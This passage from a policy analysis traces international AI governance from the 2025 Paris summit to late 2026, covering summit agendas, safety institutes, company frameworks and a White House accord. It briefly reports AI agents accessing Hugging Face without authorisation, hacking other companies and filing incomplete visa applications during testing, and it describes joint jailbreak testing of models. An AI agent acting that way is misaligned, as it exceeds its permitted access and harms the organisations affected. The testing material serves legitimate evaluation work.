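A third explanation is that the summits had been moving from safety towards development since before Paris, and by 2026 had reached a subject the Americans liked. This explanation has much to support it. France chose its broad agenda while Biden was still president, and its co-chair was India, whose approach to AI Wildeford had thought close to France's. The Brookings paper also points to demand from much of the world, where governments want to share in AI and fear that economic barriers, regulation or unsuitable systems will shut them out. Governments with those worries have their own reasons to prefer a summit about access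 over one about loss of control, regardless of what the United States signs.

The gradual shift in the agenda explains the omission of frontier AI better than anything the United States did. It doesn't explain the missing "inclusivity", because one would expect a summit about development in poorer countries to use the word. India's wish for American agreement is the more likely reason for that omission and for the renaming of the Safety Commons. The three explanations fit together fairly well. The shift in the agenda removed the frontier content, the drafting removed most of the other things the Americans disliked, and the commercial relationship gave them a reason to sign.

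Britain signed the New Delhi text, which has nothing explicit on global governance and only a few general phrases on security. Britain had found the Paris Statement wanting on the same two subjects, so by that standard it should have refused again. Both times, it made the same choice as the United States. Two occasions are not proof, and Britain had its own relationship with India to consider, but they support the suspicion some people had in 2025 that the British objection was mostly about staying close to Washington.

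### Did anyone mention the refusal?

Several accounts of the New Delhi summit mention the Paris refusals, mostly as a contrast. DGA Group called the New Delhi consensus significant because the United States and Britain had abstained the year before, and The Indian Express called the consensus a diplomatic victory for India. Neither reports that the drafters wrote the text with the refusals in mind. A Carnegie Endowment account of an interview comes closer to treating the refusals as a cause, presenting them as a reason to ask harder questions about the summit process.

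Near the start of his speech, Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, recalled that Vance had "sought to refocus the AI conversation" in Paris from safety to opportunity. He did not mention the unsigned statement. If he thought that Paris had changed the summits, he credited Vance's speech.

### Two verdicts on the declaration

Amba Kak is co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry. She told AFP that the wide endorsement of the New Delhi declaration, "especially from the US, which held out in Paris", showed that its agenda was "AI-industry approved" and would not meaningfully protect the public.

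Her argument explains the American signature better than those of the other 89 countries. The EU also signed, though it has regulated AI companies more heavily than anyone else at the summit. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented its endorsement as a way of "strengthening global AI governance", which Kratsios had totally rejected. Indian officials told The Indian Express that the focus on "democratising" AI would counter the concentration of the technology in a few companies. Wide support for a text this vague mainly shows that each government could read its own policy into it. But Kak is right that the wording changed in ways that suited companies and the White House.

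Stuart Russell was kinder, although he had condemned the Paris draft for leaving out catastrophic risks. He told AFP that the New Delhi commitments, which had even less on the subject, were "not completely inconsequential". He said the most important thing was that there were any at all, and that countries should now build on them to reach legally binding commitments.

It isn't obvious what they would build on. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, wrote in *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) that the declaration contained principles but no mechanisms for holding anyone to them, and hoped that the UN's dialogue would supply some. The Trusted AI Commons had not yet opened to the public when DGA Group published its briefing. Russell's hope would look more plausible if governments with a stake in the text were asking for something binding, but the largest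 of them had just ruled that out.

Safety was still discussed in New Delhi. Yoshua Bengio presented a new edition of the International AI Safety Report, and people at side events talked at length about biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Political and industry leaders mostly left those subjects out of their public discussions, as they had in Paris. DGA Group expected safety specialists to focus more on other meetings, such as the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell leads and which met in Paris the following week. If the specialists do leave, the summits could keep growing while becoming less important to frontier risk governance. Judging by New Delhi, that would be the result of the agendas set for Paris and New Delhi, and the American and British refusals would have played a small part at most.

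### Safety on the Geneva agenda

The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the title "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (14 August 2026) sets out two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use".

The word "safe" is back, but only as the last of three adjectives in the second priority, where it describes how people use AI. Some people worry that a developer might lose control of a model or that a model might escape during testing, and either could happen before any customer uses it. The organisers describe the framework as open enough to accommodate new developments, which leaves them room to go further.

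The Swiss government's ambitions looked limited at first. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, said in July 2026 that Switzerland wanted to establish stable processes for international dialogue on AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. But he favours minimal regulation and thinks companies should carry much of the responsibility, according to Watson's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*. The Swiss are mainly inviting ministers in charge of AI rather than heads of government. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs.

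Members of all six parliamentary groups then filed a joint motion asking the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit, with more money and a stated goal of verifiable results. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member, said that extreme risks were especially urgent, and Isabelle Chappuis of the Centre party pointed to automated cyberattacks and autonomous weapons (Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*). Andrey, who as a sponsor of the motion has reason to sound hopeful, wrote in a later column that the government had hesitated at first but now recommended accepting it (Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt*).

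These politicians argued that AI systems were improving much faster than the means of controlling them. They did not base their argument on what happened in Paris. If frontier risk returns to the centre of the summits in 2027, it will be because AI has advanced, and the two refusals will not have prevented it. Whether it will return is still undecided. On 5 October 2026, during a state visit to India, Parmelin said that Switzerland was "currently refining the thematic focus" of the summit and promised continuity with New Delhi, according to The Tribune's *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026*.

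## The network of AI safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report

Any damage the refusals did to Western cooperation on frontier AI should be easiest to find in governments' joint technical work. The officials who test models didn't need a summit declaration to keep cooperating, because they had their own forum, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network). Most of their governments also supported the International AI Safety Report.

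### Ten institutes

The founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes are Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each takes part through its AI safety institute or a government office with a similar job. They launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, less than three months before the Paris summit. The Network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes them as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety, help governments understand the risks of advanced AI, and suggest solutions that "minimize harm".

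The network's members chose four areas of work: researching the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, developing common best practices for testing it (partly by running tests together), agreeing on how to interpret the results, and sharing tools and information with countries at every level of development. They made no firm promises, writing that they "plan to" do these things and attaching "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" to all four. The mission statement was therefore no more binding than the Paris Statement.

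The American AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Network's first chair. In its fact sheet for the launch, NIST announced more than $11 million in research funding commitments and said that members would discuss a roadmap towards the Paris summit. But Trump had won the presidential election two weeks before the launch, so officials of an outgoing administration made these arrangements. Comparing the American role before and after Paris therefore also means comparing the Biden and Trump administrations.

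### How the members test a model together

The joint tests are the best evidence of practical cooperation, because they take staff time and require each institute to share its methods with the others. The network's members had published three by October 2026.

During the pilot in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks, meeting weekly to coordinate. According to Singapore AISI, the members knew that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about the model, but they wanted to find out what it took to run a joint test.

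Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which had one strand on cybersecurity and another on languages. The language strand tested whether a model's safeguards hold when people use it in languages other than English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes this strand in detail.

The testers started with 699 English prompts from three existing datasets. Some were about violent crime, non-violent crime such as money laundering, breaches of privacy, or violations of intellectual property. Others were jailbreaks, in which a user tries to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, for example so that it reveals a password. Some prompts were harmless. The institutes then translated the prompts into nine languages, including French, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu, using both human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the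 results.

Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages on Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone could download. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a different computing set-up affected the answers. A third AI model graded whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People at the institutes then graded the answers in the languages they knew and wrote down their reasons when they disagreed with the automated grader, whose grades they could overrule.

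The safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, though for both models results stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of those in English. The safeguards worked worst against jailbreaks and best on intellectual property. In several languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. The automated grader was useful but unreliable. It disagreed with human reviewers more than 5 per cent of the time in six of the ten languages, and almost 19 per cent of the time in Japanese, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which examined each member's role in all three exercises.

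These results are modest. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two models, ran the tests once per language and had few annotators. Neither model was among the most capable of its time, so the exercise was closer to practice for testing frontier AI than to an actual test of it.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine of the Network's ten members as participants, all except the United States.

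The other nine worked together more closely than before. By the count in Adan and colleagues' records, four of the ten members had run models themselves in February, and six of the nine participants did so in July. They included the EU's AI Office, which ran some of the cybersecurity tests, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reported with some pride. Kenya had previously only annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili, and now it designed ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. (Singapore still ran those tasks, and Adan and colleagues argue that taking part on such terms does not give a country the ability to test models independently.)

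So five months after the refusals, the governments that had signed in Paris were doing more joint testing with Britain, which had not.

### The American institute before and after Paris

The United States kept its AI safety officials away from the summit. On 7 February 2025, four days before the country declined to sign the declaration, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported, citing three sources, that the delegation would not include the institute's technical staff. The Deccan Herald's version of the story adds that the government had cancelled the trips of several officials, including representatives of the institute.

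The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented its second joint test in Paris on 11 and 12 February. If the travel plans held, the institute that chaired the Network did not attend.

The American role in the tests had also shrunk by then. In the pilot, the United States was one of three leaders and ran the benchmark that covered 14 languages. For the second exercise, Adan and colleagues found only that it gave "input on cyber analysis", and no American appears among the credited authors. They grade the evidence on this as low and warn that an institute may have done work that the published reports don't mention. But the members presented the finished exercise on the day of the refusal, so the refusal can't explain the smaller American role. Trump had taken office three weeks earlier, which is a much more likely explanation.

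On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He was acting under the president's direction, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). CAISI stayed inside NIST, which described it as the industry's main government contact for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025).

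Lutnick told the renamed institute to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It was also to investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems and defend American interests abroad against burdensome regulation.

Opinions differed on how much had changed. In an opinion article for Harvard's Kennedy School, Carvao (2025) described the renaming as a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

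MacKenzie is closer to the truth about what CAISI was supposed to test. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are central to frontier risk governance, so an institute that looks for them is still doing much of its old job. But Lutnick's examples omit loss of control, and requiring risks to be "demonstrable" makes it easy to neglect a danger that nobody has yet seen in practice. Carvao is more convincing about the institute's role abroad. Under Biden it had become the first chair of an international network on safety, and the new administration told it to resist foreign rules, much as Vance had done in Paris. Vance's speech expressed that policy and the refusal to sign was consistent with it, but Lutnick could have reorganised an agency in his own department without either.

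### Why "safety" left the Network's name

American officials kept going to the meetings. The Australian Government lists the United States among the participants at the directors' meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, about six weeks after Lutnick's announcement. The members also published the results there of the test that the Americans had stayed out of.

In early December the network's members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the same ten members as at the launch, including the United States, but does not mention the American chairmanship.

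The network's new name can look like a retreat from work on risk. MLex's headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025), drew attention to the missing word, and CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* treated the renaming as a change of mandate as well as name. The British government's announcement discussed trust, jobs and the adoption of AI but did not use the word "risk".

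A better reason for suspicion comes from the discussions in San Diego, which Britain's institute summarised in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed on some sensible basics: testers should decide what a test is for before they run it, explain their methods so that others can repeat them, and check their results for mistakes. But they left open whether an evaluation should use a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm in the real world. A year earlier, the same institutes had defined their purpose as understanding risks and minimising harm. (The doubt had an ordinary explanation, which is that many tests on public benchmarks measure general ability and have nothing to do with risk.)

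Alternatively, the members may have changed the network's name so that the United States would stay. By December 2025 the American and British institutes had both dropped "safety" from their own names, and the French institute and the EU's AI Office didn't have it in theirs, so "Network of AI Safety Institutes" did not fit at least four of the ten members. The other members also had an obvious interest in keeping the country with most of the leading AI companies. This evidence is circumstantial, though. The British government attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and did not suggest that Washington had asked for it.

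The members' work since then gives each interpretation some support. They planned to meet again at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and later that year they gathered in Seoul, alongside another machine-learning conference, as they completed their first best-practice document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document as a guide for independent evaluators. The guide covers how to define a test's aim, choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities, keep records, and trace errors.

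Three members also published papers on the questions left over from San Diego. Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete AI systems as well as the models inside them, and France's wrote about what to test when money and time are short. Canada's argued for openness about methods, except for material that could help someone misuse AI, such as datasets on cyberattacks or on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. Although the word "safety" had gone, the members were evidently still interested in severe harm.

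But the institutes had stopped publishing joint tests. They published three in the nine months to July 2025, and Adan and colleagues found none from the next fifteen months. The last test came out five months before the name changed, so the change is unlikely to be the reason. The institutes may have wanted to settle their methods before testing again, as the guide suggests, or they may now test together without publishing the results. Either way, outsiders have less evidence of practical cooperation than in the summer of 2025.

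The Network had existed for only 82 days when the Paris summit ended, too short a time to fairly compare its output before and after. It lost no members, kept meeting and produced more guidance. On that evidence, the renaming looks more like a cosmetic change than a retreat, although the missing tests make that conclusion tentative.

The United States has contributed little publicly since Paris. Its clearest contribution to the Network's later work is in the Seoul guide, which UK AISI says builds on NIST AI 800-2, a publication about good practice in evaluation. Testers in other countries may therefore end up following American methods. The United States began as the Network's chair and one of the three teams running the tests, but no published joint test since the pilot has an American author.

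This decline is hard to connect to the missing signature. The trips to Paris and the smaller part in the second test came before the refusal, and the president behind CAISI would have held the same views about safety institutes even if Vance had signed.

Britain's experience is a better test of whether the refusal itself did any harm, because Britain also refused but did not change government. Dudfield had warned that refusing would damage Britain's credibility on AI safety. Ten months later, the eight other governments and institutions that had signed the Paris Statement accepted Britain as coordinator of their testing network. They may have had little choice, since Britain had one of the two strongest institutes and the other was American. Even so, governments that resented the refusal could have given the job to Singapore, which had helped to lead all three joint tests. The Network also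 kept its standing, and signatories of the Paris Call on AI safety, a separate text from November 2026, recognised it.

### Who backed the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has a wider group of supporters than the Network, including China. Here the United States did eventually drop out.

Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. A government backs the report by nominating someone to an expert advisory panel, whose members comment on drafts. This support is limited, because independent experts have full discretion over the content and the report does not necessarily represent those governments' views.

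The United States stayed on the report's expert advisory panel after Paris. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), lists nominees from 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, including Saif Khan of the US Commerce Department. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members*, updated on 4 July 2025, lists Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department, as the American nominee. The United States could easily have left its place empty, as Australia and the Philippines had at that point. In November 2025, an interim update still described the panel as having representatives from 30 countries (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), which suggests that the Americans were still on it.

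The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. Its list of countries includes 29 from the first edition, among them China and Britain, but not the United States. A summary on Bengio's website gives the same total (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Bengio confirmed that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one.

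Washington had therefore withheld its support, as reported. In practice, this meant only that a name was missing from an advisory panel's list, and the experts still published their findings. But the report lost authority, because a government that wants to dismiss it can now point out that the United States no longer supports it.

The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, so the motive is uncertain. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI. It leaves out the environment, bias, privacy and copyright, all of which the first edition covered. The Americans had complained in Paris about the environment and inclusivity, and on those grounds the new edition should have been easier for the Trump administration to accept than the old one.

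A general dislike of international bodies is a more plausible explanation, since the United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026. Yet in the same month that it withheld its name from the report, it signed the New Delhi Declaration, which did not mention risk, alongside about 90 other governments. This suggests that the administration objected more to the subject of risk than to joining other governments, though different officials may have made the two decisions for unrelated reasons.

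The absence of an American name from the International AI Safety Report's panel is better evidence of a break over frontier risk than the US refusal to sign in Paris, because the report is specifically about frontier risk. But that absence came a year after Paris, and the same administration had previously kept a nominee on the panel for months. Britain, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines also stayed out of the Paris Statement, yet all five were still on the panel in 2026.

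Support for the report also shows that a summit declaration can be a poor guide to a government's interest in safety. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who announced a New Delhi Declaration without the word "safety", wrote one of the report's forewords that month and called safety and security "critical priorities". Britain's AI Security Institute supplied nine of the 14 members of the report's secretariat. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote another foreword, praising "the success of the landmark Summits" at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris.

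## Company safety commitments before and after Paris

On 21 May 2024, at the start of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 AI companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). Each company promised to publish a plan for handling severe risks before the next summit, in Paris. The promises were voluntary, so a company that kept them mainly because governments were watching might have taken them less seriously once the United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris Statement.

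### What the companies promised in Seoul

The 16 companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu AI from China and Samsung from South Korea. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that four more companies joined later. British officials were still adding names just before the Paris summit. They last updated their official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, four days before Britain declined to sign the Paris Statement.

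*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in full in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, required each company to publish a "safety framework". The framework had to set thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would become intolerable unless the company reduced them. It also had to explain how the company would keep risks below the thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They could change their approach later but promised to do so publicly and give their reasons.

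Paris was the deadline because governments also wanted their own proposals on severe risks ready by then, as the UK government announced at the end of the Seoul meeting. The companies had agreed that their thresholds should align with any relevant international agreements their home governments had joined, which linked the two efforts.

The Paris Statement contained no thresholds, so a US signature would have given American companies nothing new to align with. If it had contained thresholds, the US refusal could have affected those companies' commitments by leaving them with fewer agreements to follow.

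### Eleven frameworks, then twelve

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the companies that have published a framework for severe risks, without endorsing the frameworks. By mid-March 2025, about a month after the deadline, it listed 11 of the 20 companies. Of the other nine, seven had published nothing, IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had written one only for AI that runs on its devices.

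By December 2025 METR had added one company to its list, the American chipmaker Nvidia. The six still missing were Mistral, Zhipu, 01.AI, Minimax, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. So the number of companies keeping the promise barely changed after Paris, and no company on the list withdrew its framework.

The companies' nationalities suggest that the refusal did not release any of them from their commitments. Nine of the 11 American companies that signed the commitments had published a framework by the end of 2025. Of the six companies that had not, three are Chinese and one is French, and both countries signed the Paris Statement. American companies build most of the leading models and face more questions about them, which probably explains the difference better than anything their government did. Still, signing the statement evidently put little pressure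 on a country's own companies.

A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues of SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Other members of the team then reviewed the scores for consistency.

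Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8, and the median was 18. Hardly any company had committed to looking for kinds of risk it didn't already know about. Plans for dealing with loss of control mostly described research still to be done.

The benchmark is deliberately demanding. A company that copied every rival's best practice would still score only 54 per cent. The researchers scored what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

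Low scores are weak evidence of an effect from Paris, because most of these companies had produced their frameworks for the deadline. Changes between versions are better evidence, and xAI's are the most striking. Its February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds and a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards, but the final version, in August, had neither. The draft also committed xAI to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases, whereas under the final text it "may notify" them.

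These changes came after the refusal, so the refusal could have influenced them. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes, although the Seoul commitments require companies to give reasons. But xAI had a more immediate motive than anything that happened in Paris. In July it had released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. Had xAI kept those thresholds in August, it would have had to admit that a model it had already released exceeded them.

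### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had gone further than its competitors in the direction set at the Seoul summit. It described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it released version 3.0, which removed the promise to pause unilaterally. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) report that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

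Anthropic published a long explanation, and Stelling and colleagues hold it up as a model of how to change a framework openly. On procedure, then, it did what it had promised in Seoul. The substance is harder to defend, because the Seoul promise not to develop a dangerous model has no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) called Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed but urged the company to undo changes it had made in version 3.0. (Anthropic has revised the policy again since then, and METR's *Published company policies* has it at version 3.4.)

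Anthropic reportedly made the change because of competition. Two more signatures on the Paris Statement would have left it facing the same competitors under the same rules, because the statement did not set thresholds at which governments would stop their companies. Someone who thinks the refusal was a real break could argue that international agreement was supposed to solve this problem, since no company would lose by stopping if every government stopped its companies at the same threshold. That is a good argument for an agreement on thresholds.

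### From promises to legal duties

While some companies were weakening their promises, lawmakers were making parts of them compulsory. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time the company violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

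The laws seem to have had an effect. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. It said the frameworks had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions.

Fining companies for breaking their own rules creates an awkward incentive, because a company can lower its risk of a fine by promising less. Such a law is therefore better at getting every company to publish something than at getting any of them to promise to stop. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework", which Stelling and colleagues judged less comprehensive than the voluntary policy Anthropic had at the time. Anthropic loosened that policy two months later.

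Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law resulted from the refusal to sign. The EU had adopted its act in 2024, before the Paris summit, and California's legislature does not take part in the summits. For a company deciding what to publish in 2026, a fine under California law or an obligation under EU law mattered more than whether its government had signed a declaration that did not mention frontier AI.

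### The New Delhi commitments

The next company promises to come out of a summit were much milder. On 19 February 2026, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian IT minister, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, there are two commitments, both voluntary.

Under the first commitment, companies will share "anonymised and aggregated" findings about how people use AI, in the minister's words as reported by LatestLY. The findings are meant to help governments make policy on matters such as jobs, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026). The second commitment is to evaluate AI systems in more languages and in the settings where people use them. Vaishnaw said that the leading frontier companies had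 joined, along with Indian ones including Sarvam and Soket (Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*).

Neither commitment addresses severe risk or requires companies to set thresholds, reduce dangers or hold back a model. Testing in more languages could help a little, since the government institutes had found in joint tests that a model's safeguards are often weaker outside English. But a company could fully meet that commitment by testing only how useful its chatbot is, for example whether it gives good farming advice in Telugu.

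The New Delhi commitments did not replace the Seoul ones, and a company could keep both. The mildness of the New Delhi commitments is also hard to attribute to the American and British refusal. Vaishnaw presented them as part of a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance", and an Indian government had obvious reasons to ask about jobs and languages regardless of who signed in Paris.

### The White House accord

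By the summer of 2026 the Trump administration had itself begun to ask companies for safety measures. In June the president ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government could examine frontier models before their release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) described this as a turn away from the relative freedom companies had had since January 2025.

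On 29 September Trump went further and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement, with leaders of six American companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon had both made the Seoul commitments, but Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

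The signatories agreed to four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and makes sure the models do not break into computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator also checks it, and a committee of the company's board receives the findings and oversees repairs.

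In some respects the accord goes further than what the companies promised in Seoul. Stelling and colleagues had found that seven of the twelve frameworks made no provision for internal audit and that only three companies had a board-level risk committee, so the accord addresses two weaknesses. But none of its four layers requires a company to define an intolerable risk, or to stop if it can't reduce one, so a company could pass every audit with a model that the Seoul commitments would have obliged it to abandon.

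Nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing", as quoted in the law firm Baker Botts' briefing *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did agree to keep meeting to develop standards, and they left open the possibility that governments might turn these into law. Arnold & Porter, another law firm, suggests in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that such voluntary commitments can shape what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

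The safety incidents of 2026 explain the accord much better than Paris does. Many AI agents had accessed Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without authorisation in July, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents had hacked other companies. The accord's clause on breaking into computer systems closely fits those events. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that the companies wanted to give the public and their customers confidence that the technology works as intended, and called the agreement "a start" (The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026)).

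Jay Clayton, who heads the task force that Trump set up on 4 October, said that it was building on the accord and considering whether to make companies report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). As an example, he cited Anthropic's agents submitting incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. If reporting becomes mandatory, the United States will have moved from promises to duties, as California and the EU did, and AI incidents in 2026 will have been the reason.

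The accord's membership is the strongest evidence for the view that Paris marked a break. The British and South Korean governments had announced the Seoul commitments, and companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia had joined them. The White House accord was between the US government and six American companies, with no allied government involved. Companies and governments did sign a joint text again in November 2026, the Paris Call on AI safety. The administration would probably still have made the accord with American companies alone if it had signed the Paris Statement but otherwise behaved the same way, since Vance had already made clear in Paris that he wanted cooperation on American terms.

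The United States was willing to sign agreements with its allies on other AI questions. In November 2026 it agreed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains with nine partners, including Britain, Japan and South Korea. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that they promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. American officials were also planning talks with China on warning each other about safety problems and sharing ways to test advanced systems. Britain had helped to create the Seoul commitments, but the supply chain accord gave it no role in deciding how American companies should control their technology.

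## British AI policy after the refusal

Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact had warned that Britain would lose its credibility on AI safety by refusing to sign, while Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet hoped it would gain standing as a defender of Bletchley's legacy. Others suspected that Britain had refused mainly to stay close to Washington. Britain's actions over the next 21 months are better evidence on these questions than ministers' statements in February 2025.

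### A new name for AISI

On 14 February 2025, three days after the refusal, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Kyle gave it a new criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, and closer links with the Ministry of Defence's scientists. The institute would no longer "focus on bias or freedom of speech".

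eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called this a significant departure from the institute's mandate of 2023. Kyle insisted that its work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start.

For severe risks, the evidence supports Kyle and Hogarth. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. He had told the AI Security Institute (AISI) to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He also cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, which he said Britain could not afford to ignore. On 11 March AISI published an outline of its research on technical solutions to misuse and loss of control. Lutnick's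 instructions to the American institute in June did not mention loss of control.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* raised a different objection. It took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the military use of frontier AI, even though such systems have security weaknesses. This is a reasonable worry about what AISI might become, but it differs from a complaint that Britain had stopped caring about dangerous models.

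Three days is too short to design a new remit, a joint team with another ministry and a partnership with a defence laboratory, so the government must have been preparing the change before it refused to sign. Britain didn't copy the new name from Washington either, because the American institute kept "safety" in its title until June. American influence is easier to suspect in the decision to drop bias, because Vance had complained in Paris about ideological bias and censorship, and a British institute that avoided both subjects would have less to argue about with the White House.

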